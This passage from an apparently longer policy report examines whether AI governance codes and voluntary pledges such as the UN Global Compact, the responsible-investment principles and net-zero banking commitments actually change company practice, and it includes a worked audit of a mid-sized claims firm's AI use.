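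Neither study covers firms like the haulier or the claims firm. In the AI Company Data Initiative, even the "small" companies are listed on a stock exchange, and 33% of those worth under $2 billion published an AI strategy, compared with 60% of those worth $50 billion or more. Both studies also record only what companies publish, so they cannot show whether a company that reports no impact assessment has done one. The study found that 72% report no assessment, but Fowler, the foundation's director of responsible business, wrote in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72% "do not conduct" one.

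### Why surveys and disclosures err in opposite directions

Four practices appear in roughly comparable form in both the Australian survey and the AI Company Data Initiative.

| Practice | Australian organisations reporting it in a survey | Large companies disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | 30% | 28% |
| Human oversight | 37% (a way to intervene) | 12% (a policy) |
| Records of AI systems | 32% (structured records of use) | 3% (a formal model register) |
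| A standard or framework | 94% (including the firm's own) | 13% |

The wording, the countries and the firms all differ. But the Australian organisations are smaller, and in the Australian data larger organisations report more practices, so the difference in size should have made the Australian figures lower, not higher. Most of the gap must come from the wording and the method. The true rate for a given practice in mid-sized firms is probably somewhere between the figures in the two columns.

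Surveys overstate practice partly because it is easy to tick a box. Respondents to the Australian questionnaire were also judging their own work, since all of them set or significantly influenced their organisation's AI strategy. Organisations in the lowest group, with about a tenth of the practices in place, still rated their ability to build a responsible AI system at more than 6 out of 10.

One answer in the index may reflect such overstatement. The most common practice, at 49%, was keeping comprehensive documentation of how AI systems were developed, including the model's architecture and training. Yet only 34% of the organisations built AI themselves and 18% commissioned it from a software company, which is at most 52% combined. Unless nearly all of that 52% kept such records, some of the claims came from organisations that had simply bought their systems. Those respondents may have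 been thinking of their own settings and instructions.

Disclosure tends to understate what small firms do. In *Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016), Wickert, Scherer and Spence examine corporate social responsibility, the social and environmental duties that companies take on beyond the law. They separate "talk", meaning reports, images and documentation, from "walk", meaning policies and procedures that people follow, and argue that the work each requires depends on a firm's size. A sustainability report takes much the same work whether the firm has 100 employees or 100,000, so it takes far more work per employee in a small firm. Changing what people do is harder in a large firm, which has to coordinate dozens of departments and countries, than in a small one, where the owner can speak to staff directly. Large firms therefore tend to report more than they do, while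 small firms tend to report less.

*Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms* (Baumann-Pauly, Wickert and colleagues, 2013) compares five multinationals in Switzerland, including Nestlé and UBS, with seven textile companies there that each had fewer than 250 employees. The researchers held 29 interviews between 2007 and 2010 and checked the answers against internal documents and the views of outside groups. The multinationals, which had all joined the UN Global Compact at its launch, were far ahead in public commitments and reporting, but the textile companies were ahead in building responsible practice into daily work and involving employees, often without a written procedure.

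Twelve companies are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers chose firms likely to provide rich material, and the textile trade has dealt with these issues for longer than most. They also judged the multinationals by their formal systems and the small firms by their informal habits. That is fair to small firms, but a direct comparison then depends on the researchers' judgement.

There is some sign of the same pattern in AI. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026), an article for the National AI Centre, reports that about half of Australian small and medium-sized businesses that use AI check its output before it affects a customer. Far fewer tell customers about the AI or give them a formal way to complain. Saadeldin describes this as practice running ahead of policy. The figures come from another Fifth Quadrant survey, so the estimate of about half may be too high.

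The Australian index gives less support to the theory that small firms do more than they publish. Ticking a box takes a small firm no more effort than a large one, so the survey should have picked up unpublished practices, but small firms reported slightly fewer practices. Part of the reason may be the list itself, which includes committees, change-management programmes and outside consultants that a firm of 60 people hardly needs. The smallest organisations did report having a way for people to intervene in AI decisions about as often as the average (39% against 37%). Testing, however, takes skill and time that don't shrink with the number of employees. Wickert and colleagues' argument probably holds for habits such as reading a summary before acting on it, but not for work such as measuring bias.

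A mid-sized firm fits neither of the two types well. With 180 employees, the claims firm is too large for its founder to watch everyone and too small to employ people to write reports. If it says nothing about AI on its website, that should count as very little evidence either way about its practice, and its answers to a questionnaire are best treated as the most it could be doing.

### Checking one firm

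An insurer deciding whether to trust the claims firm needs evidence that would be hard to produce unless the firm did what it says, and a second source to compare that evidence with. It doesn't need a national average for this decision.

| Evidence | What to ask for | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | A dated list of every AI system in use, with its supplier, purpose and users | Software invoices and card statements |
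| Named owner | One person with the power to stop a system | That person's account of last using the power |
| Test records | Dated results, failures included, for a stated version | A sample that the insurer tests again |
| Incident log | Entries with dates, causes and fixes | Customers' own records of complaints |
| A decision the policy changed | Something the firm delayed, dropped or did differently | Minutes or emails from the time |

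Suppose the insurer sends an auditor in December 2026, and the claims firm produces an inventory of four systems: the assistant, a coding tool, a transcription service and a program that drafts marketing copy. The finance department's card statements show a fifth, a subscription tool that the personnel manager uses to rank job applicants. Nobody meant to hide it, but the firm's policy promises a risk assessment for every system that affects people's prospects, and the inventory omits the only one that affects the firm's own applicants. The auditor would learn more about the firm's practice from this omission than from the policy.

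The inventory should also record which version of the rented model the assistant runs on, because otherwise no one can tell whether a test result still applies.

Only 25% of the organisations in the Australian index had clearly designated roles for responsible AI, so a firm that names someone has already done more than most of them. But what the named person can do matters more. If the claims firm's policy names the compliance manager, who has one day a week for the subject and no say over releases, that manager is responsible in name only. The head of claims quality is more important, having switched off the water-damage suggestions in August. The auditor should speak to that person privately and ask who objected.

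The firm can give the auditor its two specialists' weekly sheets as test records, since the 1.5% error rate in its report comes from them. The auditor can't repeat all 2,600 checks, but can re-read a random sample of the summaries that the specialists passed. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* summaries contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Sixty error-free summaries would therefore put the rate of missed errors below 5%, enough to rule out gross carelessness. Showing that it is below 1.5% would take 200, perhaps a week's work. The auditor can stop early if the first 20 summaries contain several missed errors.

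The firm's plan to test claims written in a second language would earn half marks on the Australian index. The auditor should give it no marks until there are results, and should note the promised start in February 2027.

An incident log is easiest to judge by the entries that reflect badly on the firm. The claims firm reported that it failed to tell insurers about three errors within two working days, so its log should include those three, with a reason for each. An empty log for a product that people use every day would suggest that nobody is keeping it. The auditor can also ask two insurers how many summaries their handlers corrected in August. If one insurer's handlers corrected 50 and the log has only six from that insurer, something is wrong, though perhaps on the insurer's side, because handlers often fix errors without reporting them.

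A changed decision is the hardest item to fake and the one a firm is most likely to lack. It might be postponing a release after a bad test, or turning away a customer that wanted refusals to go out without a human decision. The August switch-off is a good candidate, since it inconvenienced every insurer that relied on the suggestions. Minutes from the first week of August would show whether the head of claims quality cited the policy's error limit, or whether the largest insurer had already threatened to leave. If the insurer had, the firm still behaved well, but it probably would have done the same without a policy. A firm that adopted its policy only three months ago may have had no occasion to use it, so the auditor should ask again in a year before concluding anything from the lack of an example.

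## Separating the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins: the UN Global Compact

The claims firm's logs and minutes may satisfy an auditor that it checks its summaries carefully, but that doesn't show that it does so because it adopted a code. AI codes are too new for anyone to have established whether adopting one changes what a firm does. The UN Global Compact, a United Nations initiative for responsible business, started in 2000, and researchers have tried several ways to separate the effect of membership from differences between the firms that join and those that don't.

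### How the Compact works

Members commit to ten principles: two on human rights, four on labour, three on the environment and one on corruption, added in 2004. They are as broad as the OECD's AI principles. Under one, businesses should take a precautionary approach to environmental challenges, and each business decides for itself what that means. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive supporting the principles.

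After that, its main duty is to publish a yearly report. According to UN Global Compact Network Italy's *Communication on Progress*, the first is due in the year after the company joins. It consists of a statement signed by the chief executive and either a completed questionnaire or the company's own sustainability report. The UN Global Compact says on its *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* page that the answers will not be scored or ranked.

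The 2026 reporting deadline was 31 July, according to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide*. Companies that missed it now appear on the Compact's website as "non-communicating", and on 1 January 2027 the Compact will remove those that still have not reported. Removed companies can apply to rejoin if they send a new report.

A company is much less likely to lose its membership over its conduct than for failing to report. Under the UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy*, staff can ask a member to respond to a credible allegation of systematic or egregious abuse. As a last resort they can remove the member, usually only if it has admitted the abuse, a court has found against it, or its listing harms the Compact's reputation. The policy states that the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor or measure performance.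 A company can therefore keep or lose its membership based on whether it reports every July, regardless of how good its working conditions are.

The UN Global Compact counted over 23,000 member companies in more than 160 countries when it announced its strategy for 2026 to 2030. Many of them are small. Ten of 12 new members it listed in early November 2026 were small or medium-sized enterprises. Such firms made up 67% of the companies that joined in Italy in 2025, according to UN Global Compact Network Italy's *Sustainability, record membership in 2025 for the Italian Network*.

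Many members also leave. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page listed 20,587 removed organisations on 17 April 2026, up from 19,165 on 6 May 2025. That total includes universities and charities, and is not far short of the number of companies that belong today. The *Non-Communicating Participants* page listed another 4,702 organisations that had not reported as of 4 September 2026, about a fifth of the membership. Many of those will presumably report before the end of the year, since far fewer were removed in the previous cycle.

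The Compact began removing companies in January 2008, starting with 394. According to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*, the 372 companies removed between July and December of that year made up 10% of those due to report. In the same six months 729 companies joined, so the total kept rising.

### The selection effect, in invented numbers

Suppose a rating agency scores firms from 0 to 100 on how they treat workers and the environment. Some of these firms join the Compact, and others of the same size in the same industries do not.

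| | Score before joining | Score three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Non-joiners | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Gap | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Members were 10 points ahead of the other firms before any of them joined, and 9 points ahead three years later. The original lead is the selection effect, which membership did not cause. Over the three years, the joiners improved by 4 points and the others by 5, so the best estimate of the effect of joining is minus one point.

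Researchers call this calculation difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. It removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as a founder who cares about safety, and of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new labour law.

The calculation assumes that the joiners would also have gained 5 points if they had stayed out, which nobody can check directly. They might have gained less, because a firm that scores 60 has already fixed the easy problems and its next few points may be harder to earn. They might also have gained more, for example if a firm joined because its board had just hired a sustainability manager. The manager would probably have raised the score anyway, but the calculation would count that gain as an effect of the Compact.

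Matching improves the comparison by pairing each joiner with non-joiners that resembled it before it joined, ideally in score as well as size and industry. If the non-joiners that started at 60 rose only to 62, then by this comparison the joiners gained 2 points from membership. The joiners' scores are the same as before, but the new comparison group changes the Compact's estimated effect from slightly harmful to slightly helpful.

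Researchers can match firms only on what they can measure, and databases often lack firms' reasons for joining. Orzes, Moretto and colleagues (2018), in *United Nations Global Compact*, reviewed 96 studies of the Compact and grouped the motives they found. Some companies joined under pressure from campaigners, customers, governments, investors or employees. Others joined to improve their reputation or results, to belong to a network, or because they cared about ethics. Several of these motives could change a firm's practice without the Compact. For example, if a supplier signs the Compact and installs safer machinery because its largest customer wants both, a simple comparison with non-members would wrongly attribute the machinery to the Compact.

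Of the 96 studies of the UN Global Compact that Orzes and colleagues reviewed, 51 were conceptual rather than empirical.

### What the comparisons found

The simplest comparison is also the most favourable to the Compact. *Commitment vs. Practice* (EcoVadis, 2019) compared the latest scorecards, dated October 2015 to July 2018, of 2,617 members and 26,991 other companies. Members averaged 54 out of 100 and the others 42. Among companies with 26 to 999 employees, nearly the same range as mid-sized firms, members scored 56 and non-members 43.

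EcoVadis sells sustainability ratings and has endorsed the Compact for more than ten years, so it had some interest in a good result. However, it removed the points that its scoring normally gives for endorsing the Compact. Its figures also allow a crude form of matching. Members outscored non-members by 14 points among large companies and 13 among smaller ones, and by 13 points in countries that EcoVadis considers risky and 11 elsewhere. Neither size nor country risk therefore explains much of the members' lead.

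EcoVadis had only one scorecard per company, however, so nobody can tell whether members were already 12 points ahead when they joined. The report is inconsistent about whether joining improves performance. The key findings state that participation does not lead to better performance "in and of itself", but a later page says that endorsement leads to better performance overall. The conclusion encourages large companies to promote the principles among their suppliers, so a purchasing manager who read only that section would infer a causal effect that the data can't support.

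*“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) has the before-and-after data that EcoVadis lacked. It follows 2,950 listed US companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 were members of the Compact. Critics use “bluewashing” to describe companies using their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to distract from a poor record.

Their measure came from KLD, whose analysts marked each company every year on a list of "strengths" and "concerns". Environmental strengths included recycling and pollution-prevention programmes, which earned a mark whether or not they worked. Concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and controversies over workers' rights in the supply chain. Berliner and Prakash treated strengths as cheap and rather superficial, and concerns as signs of problems that were expensive to fix. An earlier study by Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel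 (2009) supports this reading for the environment. It found that KLD's concerns were related to companies' past and future pollution, while its strengths were not.

Companies that later joined already had more strengths and more concerns than others. After joining, they gained about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns per company than non-members did. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members took low-cost steps for show and avoided the expensive ones.

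The result for concerns had the same direction in each of several tests, but its size changed. Comparing each member with five non-members of similar sales and profits shrank both estimates by about a third. Also requiring the companies to be in the same broad sector reduced the estimate for concerns to about half of the original. Part of the apparent effect of joining was therefore a difference between types of company.

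Another limitation is that Berliner and Prakash matched companies on size, profits and sector but not on their earlier ratings. They may therefore have compared members that already had problems at their factories with non-members that did not. They suspected that companies joined partly to repair a damaged reputation. If so, some of the later concerns could be existing problems that would have worsened even if the companies had not joined.

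The result for strengths is less secure. In a version that measured proportional change and kept each company's own starting point, members' strengths did not rise significantly. Members' larger absolute gain may only reflect their higher starting point, since if every company's strengths grow by a fifth, those that started with more gain more in absolute terms. In the same version, concerns rose by about 18% at members, with a margin of error that just reaches zero.

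Analysts and campaigners may also look harder at companies that have joined the Compact, and so find more to criticise. Berliner and Prakash tried to allow for this and still found more concerns among members. However, the model they used for this test could not account for lasting differences between individual companies, so it does not fully rule out this explanation.

They also used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that pushes a company to join but doesn't otherwise affect its conduct. They chose the number of other companies in the same industry that had already joined, at home and in seven other countries. The resulting estimates were several times larger than the rest, but they should probably count for little. The choice is open to doubt because a scandal in the clothing industry, for example, could lead many clothing companies to join and also bring more criticism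 on all of them.

Members' concerns did not fall relative to those of other companies in any version of the analysis. This is good evidence that membership did not fix expensive problems in this group during its first decade. The evidence that membership made them worse is much weaker. Berliner and Prakash warn that the results may not apply to smaller members or to other countries.

Two theses provide more recent evidence, though both deserve less weight than published research because they have probably had less scrutiny. A Norwegian thesis uses difference-in-differences and instrumental variables to compare 294 members with more than 12,000 other companies from 2007 to 2020. After joining, members' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance got worse relative to the others, and their financial performance did not change significantly. Share prices did not react significantly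 to announcements of joining either, so investors don't seem to have treated membership as news.

In that thesis, the companies that were already above their industry's average before joining drove the decline. The researchers took this as a sign of decoupling. But a company may score above average partly because it had a good year, and its score then tends to fall back whether or not it joined. Comparing those members with non-members that also started above average would help separate the two explanations.

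The other thesis, *United Nations Global Compact* (Radboud University, Netherlands, 2025), covers large American and European companies in the S&P 500 and STOXX Europe 600 share indices from 2019 to 2023. Members scored higher than non-members on every principle, as EcoVadis would have predicted, but non-members improved faster. The invented table shows the same pattern.

A separate analysis in the thesis covered only companies that changed their membership status during those years. Its result was better for the Compact, with modest but significant improvements after companies committed, especially on human rights and labour. Comparing each company before and after the change rules out lasting differences between companies, but doesn't by itself rule out a general rise in scores. Non-members' scores were also rising, and faster than members', so part of the gain among companies that switched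 is likely to be that general rise.

The evidence is weakest for the firms this report is about. The studies that observed companies before and after joining cover large listed ones, and the comparison that includes companies of the claims firm's size uses data from only one point in time. A small firm could plausibly gain more from membership than a multinational, because the questionnaire may prompt people there to think about forced labour among its suppliers for the first time. It could also gain less, if the compliance manager fills in the form alone and nobody else reads it. The studies described here don't show which is more common.

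### Members that stay and members that drop out

Stefan Schembera (2018) compared members of the Compact with one another and found that those that had belonged longer had put its principles into practice more fully. This fits the idea that members learn slowly, but turnover could also explain it if companies that did less were more likely to leave.

Suppose ten firms join the Compact in the same year, five scoring 40 and five scoring 60, and their scores never change. Over the next few years the weaker five stop reporting, and the Compact removes them. The members' average score rises from 50 to 60, although no firm has improved. To avoid mistaking this rise for an effect of joining, a researcher has to keep following the firms that leave. Berliner and Prakash did so in a small way, by counting as members four companies that the Compact later removed for not reporting.

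Jette Steen Knudsen (2011) found that the Compact was more likely to remove small firms than large ones, and that it removed fewer firms from countries with well-functioning public institutions. Andreas Rasche and colleagues (2022) also found a higher risk of removal among small and medium-sized firms. Removal usually follows a missed report, so it is poor evidence of how a small firm treats its workers. Wickert and colleagues' argument about the cost of reporting in small firms also applies here.

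Departures also change the mix of members. If small firms join in large numbers and leave sooner, long-standing members will be larger on average than new ones, so comparing the two groups partly compares large firms with small ones.

According to Global Compact Network Switzerland & Liechtenstein, 42% of the small and medium-sized members in its network use their report to the Compact as their only form of sustainability reporting. If the Compact removes one of these firms, outsiders may lose the only account of its practice that it has published, but the removal would not show that the practice had stopped.

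### Whether talk becomes practice

Supporters of the Compact have long argued that critics judge it against a purpose it never had. John Ruggie, one of its architects, described it in 2002 as a learning forum where companies would describe what they had done, discuss it with unions, campaigners and UN staff, and gradually agree on what good practice was. Georg Kell, its director at the time, explained in 2010 that the barrier to entry was deliberately low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. If the Compact works that way, many new members should have poor records, and the early studies would have assessed them before they had time to improve.

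Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen (2013) broadened this argument. They held that a company's talk about ideals it has not reached can help bring about change, because staff and outsiders start to expect the company to live up to it. The claims firm has already given its customers grounds for such an expectation with its promise about second-language claims for February 2027. If an insurer asks for the results in the spring, the compliance manager will have to produce them or explain the delay, and either is harder than answering would have been if the firm had promised nothing.

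This depends on somebody asking. The promise to insurers is specific and dated, and its readers use the product. An employee in a meeting has much less to quote from a chief executive's letter supporting ten principles.

Patrick Haack, Dirk Martignoni and Dennis Schoeneborn proposed a sequence that would reconcile the critics and the supporters. At first, outsiders can see little of what members do, so joining demands little and many firms join for appearance's sake. Later, when outsiders can see more, a firm that has publicly belonged for years finds it awkward to leave and risky to fall short, so it starts to do what it had only claimed to do. Limited visibility at the start would therefore be useful, because strict early checks would have kept most firms away.

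Three business-school researchers in New York tested this idea on US corporations that had joined the Compact. Their results supported the conditions that Haack and his colleagues had proposed, and the researchers stressed the importance of learning over time. This is encouraging, but it does not overturn Berliner and Prakash's findings, because the researchers asked under what conditions members move from ceremonial to substantive adoption. Members can do so while similar companies outside the Compact improve just as much.

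Reports can also become more impressive without any change in practice. In *Between Substance and Symbolism*, Tobón-Orozco, Pla-Barber and Alegre (2025) studied 271 Colombian members between 2014 and 2019. Companies reported stronger climate commitments when they had more resources for governance and information, and also when they made more use of "organisational façades", the researchers' term for symbolic displays that reassure outsiders. The study covers only members and measures reported commitments, so it cannot show what happened to emissions. It is still a reason for caution about findings that members improve with time when the evidence comes from their own reports, because members may only be getting better at writing them.

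The optimistic view can be tested only with a time limit, because any result so far is compatible with the claim that members will improve eventually. If the claim is instead that members will cut their worst problems faster than similar firms within five years, results could contradict it, and the two views would predict different things.

| What to measure | If members learn slowly | If joining is only for show |
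|---|---|---|
| Gap between members and matched non-members, year by year | Moves in members' favour after a few years | Stays where it was, or moves once and stops |
| Order of changes | Written policies first, expensive changes later | Written policies only |
| Firms that leave | Still do better than similar firms that never joined | Look like similar firms that never joined |
| Effect of closer scrutiny | Weak members improve | Weak members leave or write better reports |

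The measurements should come from sources that the firm does not write itself, such as emissions records, injury statistics or court findings. According to Berliner and Prakash, a new member could once go four years without filing a report before the Compact removed it, and in 2009 the Compact cut this to two. Researchers can use that change to study the effect of closer scrutiny. If learning depends on outsiders being able to see more, members should have improved faster after the change than before it. The change was small, though, because the Compact still did not verify what members wrote.

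Existing studies can't settle the matter because they cover short periods. Berliner and Prakash's data end in 2010, and some of their 42 companies had joined only the year before, so a process that takes ten years would hardly have shown up. The Norwegian thesis covers a longer period and still found a decline, which makes the optimistic view harder to hold for large companies. No single study seems to have followed small companies that joined, ones that left and similar ones that never joined.

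### Applying this to the Hiroshima reports

The selection effect probably matters even more for the Hiroshima reporting framework. Firms that follow the Tokyo handbook's advice to build their AI governance before reporting will already be ahead of others when they file, so a survey that finds them ahead a year later will show very little about whether reporting changed their practice. The 14 of the first 20 organisations that renewed are a further selection from that group. Their second reports may well be better than the average first report because organisations with less to say did not come back.

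The distinction between cheap and expensive practices also applies to AI principles, with some adjustment. A written AI policy, a committee and a line about human oversight are the counterparts of KLD's strengths. The counterparts of its concerns would be wrongful refusals, repeated faults and unanswered complaints. An evaluator who counts only policies is likely to find that adopting the code worked, because firms write policies when they prepare reports.

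The Compact's disappointing record does not carry over directly to AI principles. Its members have promised to deal with problems that may be several suppliers away or require a new production line to fix. The claims firm can correct a bad instruction to its rented model in an afternoon, and its customers can see the difference the next day. If the Hiroshima code has any effect on a firm like this, it could appear within months, so there is less reason to wait ten years to look for it.

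A bigger obstacle is that the Hiroshima reports are recent and few. The oldest date from the spring of 2025, so nobody can yet study the effects of long membership. The Compact received nearly 15,000 progress reports in 2024 alone, while the OECD list has 60 reports, with too few from mid-sized firms for a meaningful average.

The small total would not by itself rule out a study. Berliner and Prakash had only 42 members, but they also had yearly ratings of every company in their sample, members or not, for up to 11 years. Nobody publishes such ratings of how firms handle AI. The Australian index surveys different respondents each time, and the studies of large companies' disclosures began after the first Hiroshima reports. Without a measurement from before a firm joined, an evaluator can only repeat EcoVadis's comparison.

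The OECD's pledge list offers a partial substitute for matching. The organisations on it that missed their 2026 report were also willing to pledge, so they are probably more like those that reported than a random group of firms would be. The comparison is still imperfect, because some may have missed the deadline because their governance was poorly organised, which would make those that reported look better for reasons unrelated to the report.

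AI improves even when the firms using it do nothing, a complication that the Compact's researchers did not face to the same degree. Suppose the claims firm's error rate falls from 1.5% to 1.1% in the year after its first report, while the rate at a rival that rents the same model and has never heard of the code falls from 2.0% to 1.5%. Both firms may simply have received a better model from the laboratory. The claims firm's rate fell by 0.4 percentage points and the rival's by 0.5, which suggests that reporting did not help. Proportionally, the claims firm's rate fell by 27% and the rival's by 25%, which suggests that it did. The conclusion depends on which measure the evaluator chooses, and a difference this small supports neither conclusion.

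An insurer that buys from both firms could test them more fairly than any register allows. Each year, its own staff would check the same number of summaries from each supplier's assistant, for similar types of claim, against the original files. The checks would need to start before a supplier joins and continue if it stops reporting.

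## What ESG pledges show about promises and results

An ESG pledge is a voluntary public promise on environmental, social or governance matters, and records held by others often help show whether the signatory kept it. Large investors file lists of the shares they own, American agencies publish the penalties they impose, and many European factories must report verified emissions. Researchers have used these records to follow investors, companies and banks after they signed. Like studies of the UN Global Compact, this research mostly compares signatories with similar organisations that did not sign.

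### Investors who promised to invest responsibly

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) began in 2006 with UN support and had close to 4,000 signatories by the end of 2021. In the first principle, investors promise to consider ESG issues when they decide what to buy. The principles do not specify how much this should change a portfolio.

Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, compared what signatories promised with the shares they held. They averaged each company's scores from up to three ESG rating agencies, then averaged those scores across each investor's holdings, weighted by value. Their data cover 684 signatories from 2003 to 2017. Outside the US, signatories' portfolios scored 13% of a standard deviation higher than those of other investors, after allowing for size and similar differences. That gap would lift an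 investor from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. After joining, these signatories' scores also rose by 14% of a standard deviation relative to matched investors that had not joined.

American signatories scored no better than American non-signatories and did not improve after signing. The signatories that scored worst reported not using ESG factors to choose shares, which was the first thing they had promised to do. Their portfolios scored 26% of a standard deviation below those of American non-signatories.

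Signing brought American funds more money but hardly changed their ESG scores. Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, followed 448 actively managed US funds for six quarters before and after their managers signed. Net inflows rose by 4.9% of a fund's assets per quarter, which compounds to about a third over 18 months. ESG scores fell by an estimated 0.04 on the 0-to-10 scale of the rating agency MSCI, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Scores improved slightly only for funds with more than 100 stocks, which Kim and Yoon treated as quantitatively managed.

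The main objection is that a fund can keep its promise without changing its holdings, by pressing the companies it already owns to behave better. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they could not observe such private conversations, but Gibson Brandon and colleagues looked for indirect signs of them. American signatories reported less of this pressure than investors elsewhere, and the portfolios of those that did report it had no better scores in later years. Private pressure therefore probably doesn't explain much of the American result, though it may have worked in individual cases.

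### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 signatories committed to delivering value to all their stakeholders, including employees and communities as well as shareholders. The statement set no targets or deadlines.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 listed signatories with other companies, weighted to resemble them in size and industry. Its main measure was a database of federal penalties above $5,000, mostly for breaches of safety, employment and environmental law. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have a violation in 2018 or 2020, and the gap did not narrow after they signed. They also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue.

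This evidence covers only the two years after the statement, both during the pandemic. Penalties also depend on where inspectors go, and a company with many warehouses gives them more to inspect than one with a few large offices. That could explain part of the 21-point gap, but it explains less well why the gap stayed the same, unless inspectors also changed where they looked.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, reviewed more than 600 corporate documents from 128 signatories. Two years after the statement, most of the companies had governance guidelines that still put shareholders first, including most of those that had revised their guidelines in the meantime. Shareholders at 26 companies proposed steps to put the statement into effect, and all 26 companies opposed them, most explaining that signing did not require any change. This makes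 it hard to credit the statement with any improvement in conduct. The documents are weak evidence about conduct itself, however, because a company can treat its staff better without amending its guidelines.

In *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, Dammann and Lawrence (2024) used ESG scores from the data company Refinitiv and reached a more favourable conclusion about largely the same companies. Signatories already scored higher than other companies in 2019, and in the next two years they improved further on employees and communities. They were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

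Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies ranked signatories above their peers, but their earlier work had found that such scores follow how much a company discloses, not its record of violations or emissions. Leaving Russia is harder to dismiss as evidence, because companies lost business by doing it.

Dammann and Lawrence see signing mainly as a signal of an executive's values. Executives who don't share the statement's values are more likely to be caught breaking it, so those who do share them should be readier to sign. If Dammann and Lawrence are right, a signature could help an insurer choose the more careful supplier even if signing changed nothing. But a government that wants to know whether its code works needs evidence that signing changed what firms do.

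### Banks with net-zero commitments

Banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance made a more precise promise, to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero emissions by 2050 and, within 18 months of joining, to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. Each bank named the industries it would start with. Deutsche Bank, for example, set targets for oil and gas, power generation, transport and steel. By early 2024 the alliance had more than 138 members with over 40% of the world's banking assets.

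Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) tested this promise in *Business as Usual*, using the European Central Bank's register of company loans. They examined whether banks that had joined reduced their lending to the targeted industries, relative to their lending to other industries, more than banks that had not joined.

They found no sign that members had withdrawn from their targeted industries, and their estimates rule out a difference of more than 2.6%. Members did not charge these industries higher interest or expand their financing of renewable power faster than other banks. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets, and their verified emissions did not fall significantly. Members' MSCI ESG ratings rose substantially after they joined.

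In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that committed banks reduced credit to the industries they had targeted, but no more than other banks did. A member could therefore have truthfully announced that it was lending less to polluters, and a reader who didn't know that other banks had cut back at least as much would have credited the alliance.

The strongest objection is that it may be too early to judge the pledges. Most of the interim targets are due in 2030, and a bank that plans to help a steelmaker replace its furnaces may have to lend it more money first. The tests of verified emissions and renewable lending partly address this objection, but neither can show what will happen by 2030.

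The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed before its members' 2030 targets came due. It shut down on 3 October 2025, having lost members since Donald Trump's election victory the previous November, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). ESG Dive (2025) reported that the remaining members had voted to offer guidance instead of membership. Before the closure, the banks that had left, apart from Wells Fargo, appeared to be keeping their own net-zero pledges, though Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets* found that these had little in common. Anyone who wants to check the 2030 targets will have to gather them bank by bank, and it would help to save copies now.

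### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

Company targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions include a number and a year, so anyone can look up the result after that year. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) did this for 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. About 60% met their targets and 9% missed them. For the other 31%, the targets disappeared from the companies' reporting.

The success rate therefore depends on the missing third. It would be about 91% if all of those companies met their targets and 60% if none did. The true rate is probably closer to 60%, because a company that has met its target has good reason to report it.

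Even the 60% is hard to interpret, because companies set their own targets and can choose easy ones. Emissions also fell in 2020 when the pandemic closed factories and grounded aircraft. Jiang and colleagues report which promises companies kept, but without a comparison group their results don't show whether the targets reduced emissions.

### Evidence that pledges are not empty

Signatories of the responsible-investment principles outside the US did improve modestly. Research from Tilburg University in the Netherlands offers a broader defence of company policies. *Decoupling among CSR policies, programs, and impacts* (2016) used a sustainability agency's ratings of about 1,000 large companies in 24 countries. It examined whether policies on corporate social responsibility went together with programmes to carry them out, and whether those programmes went together with results.

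They found no support for complete decoupling, where policies have no connection to programmes or results. On most issues, companies with detailed policies had better programmes. Companies with broad programmes that set targets and strict deadlines had better results, and even a weak programme was associated with better results than none. Companies that made the board responsible also tended to have better programmes.

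Although the evidence is against a complete decoupling of pledges from results, the gap between them may be large. The same agency rated policies, programmes and results, and an analyst impressed by a company's policies might have judged its results generously. The link between policies and results may also exist partly because companies that already performed well were more likely to adopt policies. The finding on targets and deadlines is still useful for AI codes, which seldom contain either.

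Meqbel, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Corporate Environmental Innovation and Environmental Decoupling*, using 10,463 yearly observations of large and mid-cap listed companies. Companies that had developed cleaner products or processes showed a smaller gap between their environmental disclosures and their environmental performance. Such investments are a better sign of intent than a policy because they are expensive and hard to reverse. However, "mid-cap" refers to stock-market value, and these companies are generally much bigger than the claims firm.

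### Why the results differ

Across all countries, signatories of the investment principles had better social and governance scores than other investors, but not better environmental ones. The Roundtable companies improved most on employees and communities in Refinitiv's scores. Social promises are probably easier to keep because they cost less. A company can start a training scheme within one year's budget but may need a decade to replace its furnaces.

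The country also matters. Gibson Brandon and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor American result. American funds had more to gain commercially, because they attracted more money after signing and funds elsewhere did not. American law left investors unsure whether they were allowed to consider ESG issues. And responsible investing had a shorter history in the US, so clients may have put less pressure on funds to follow through.

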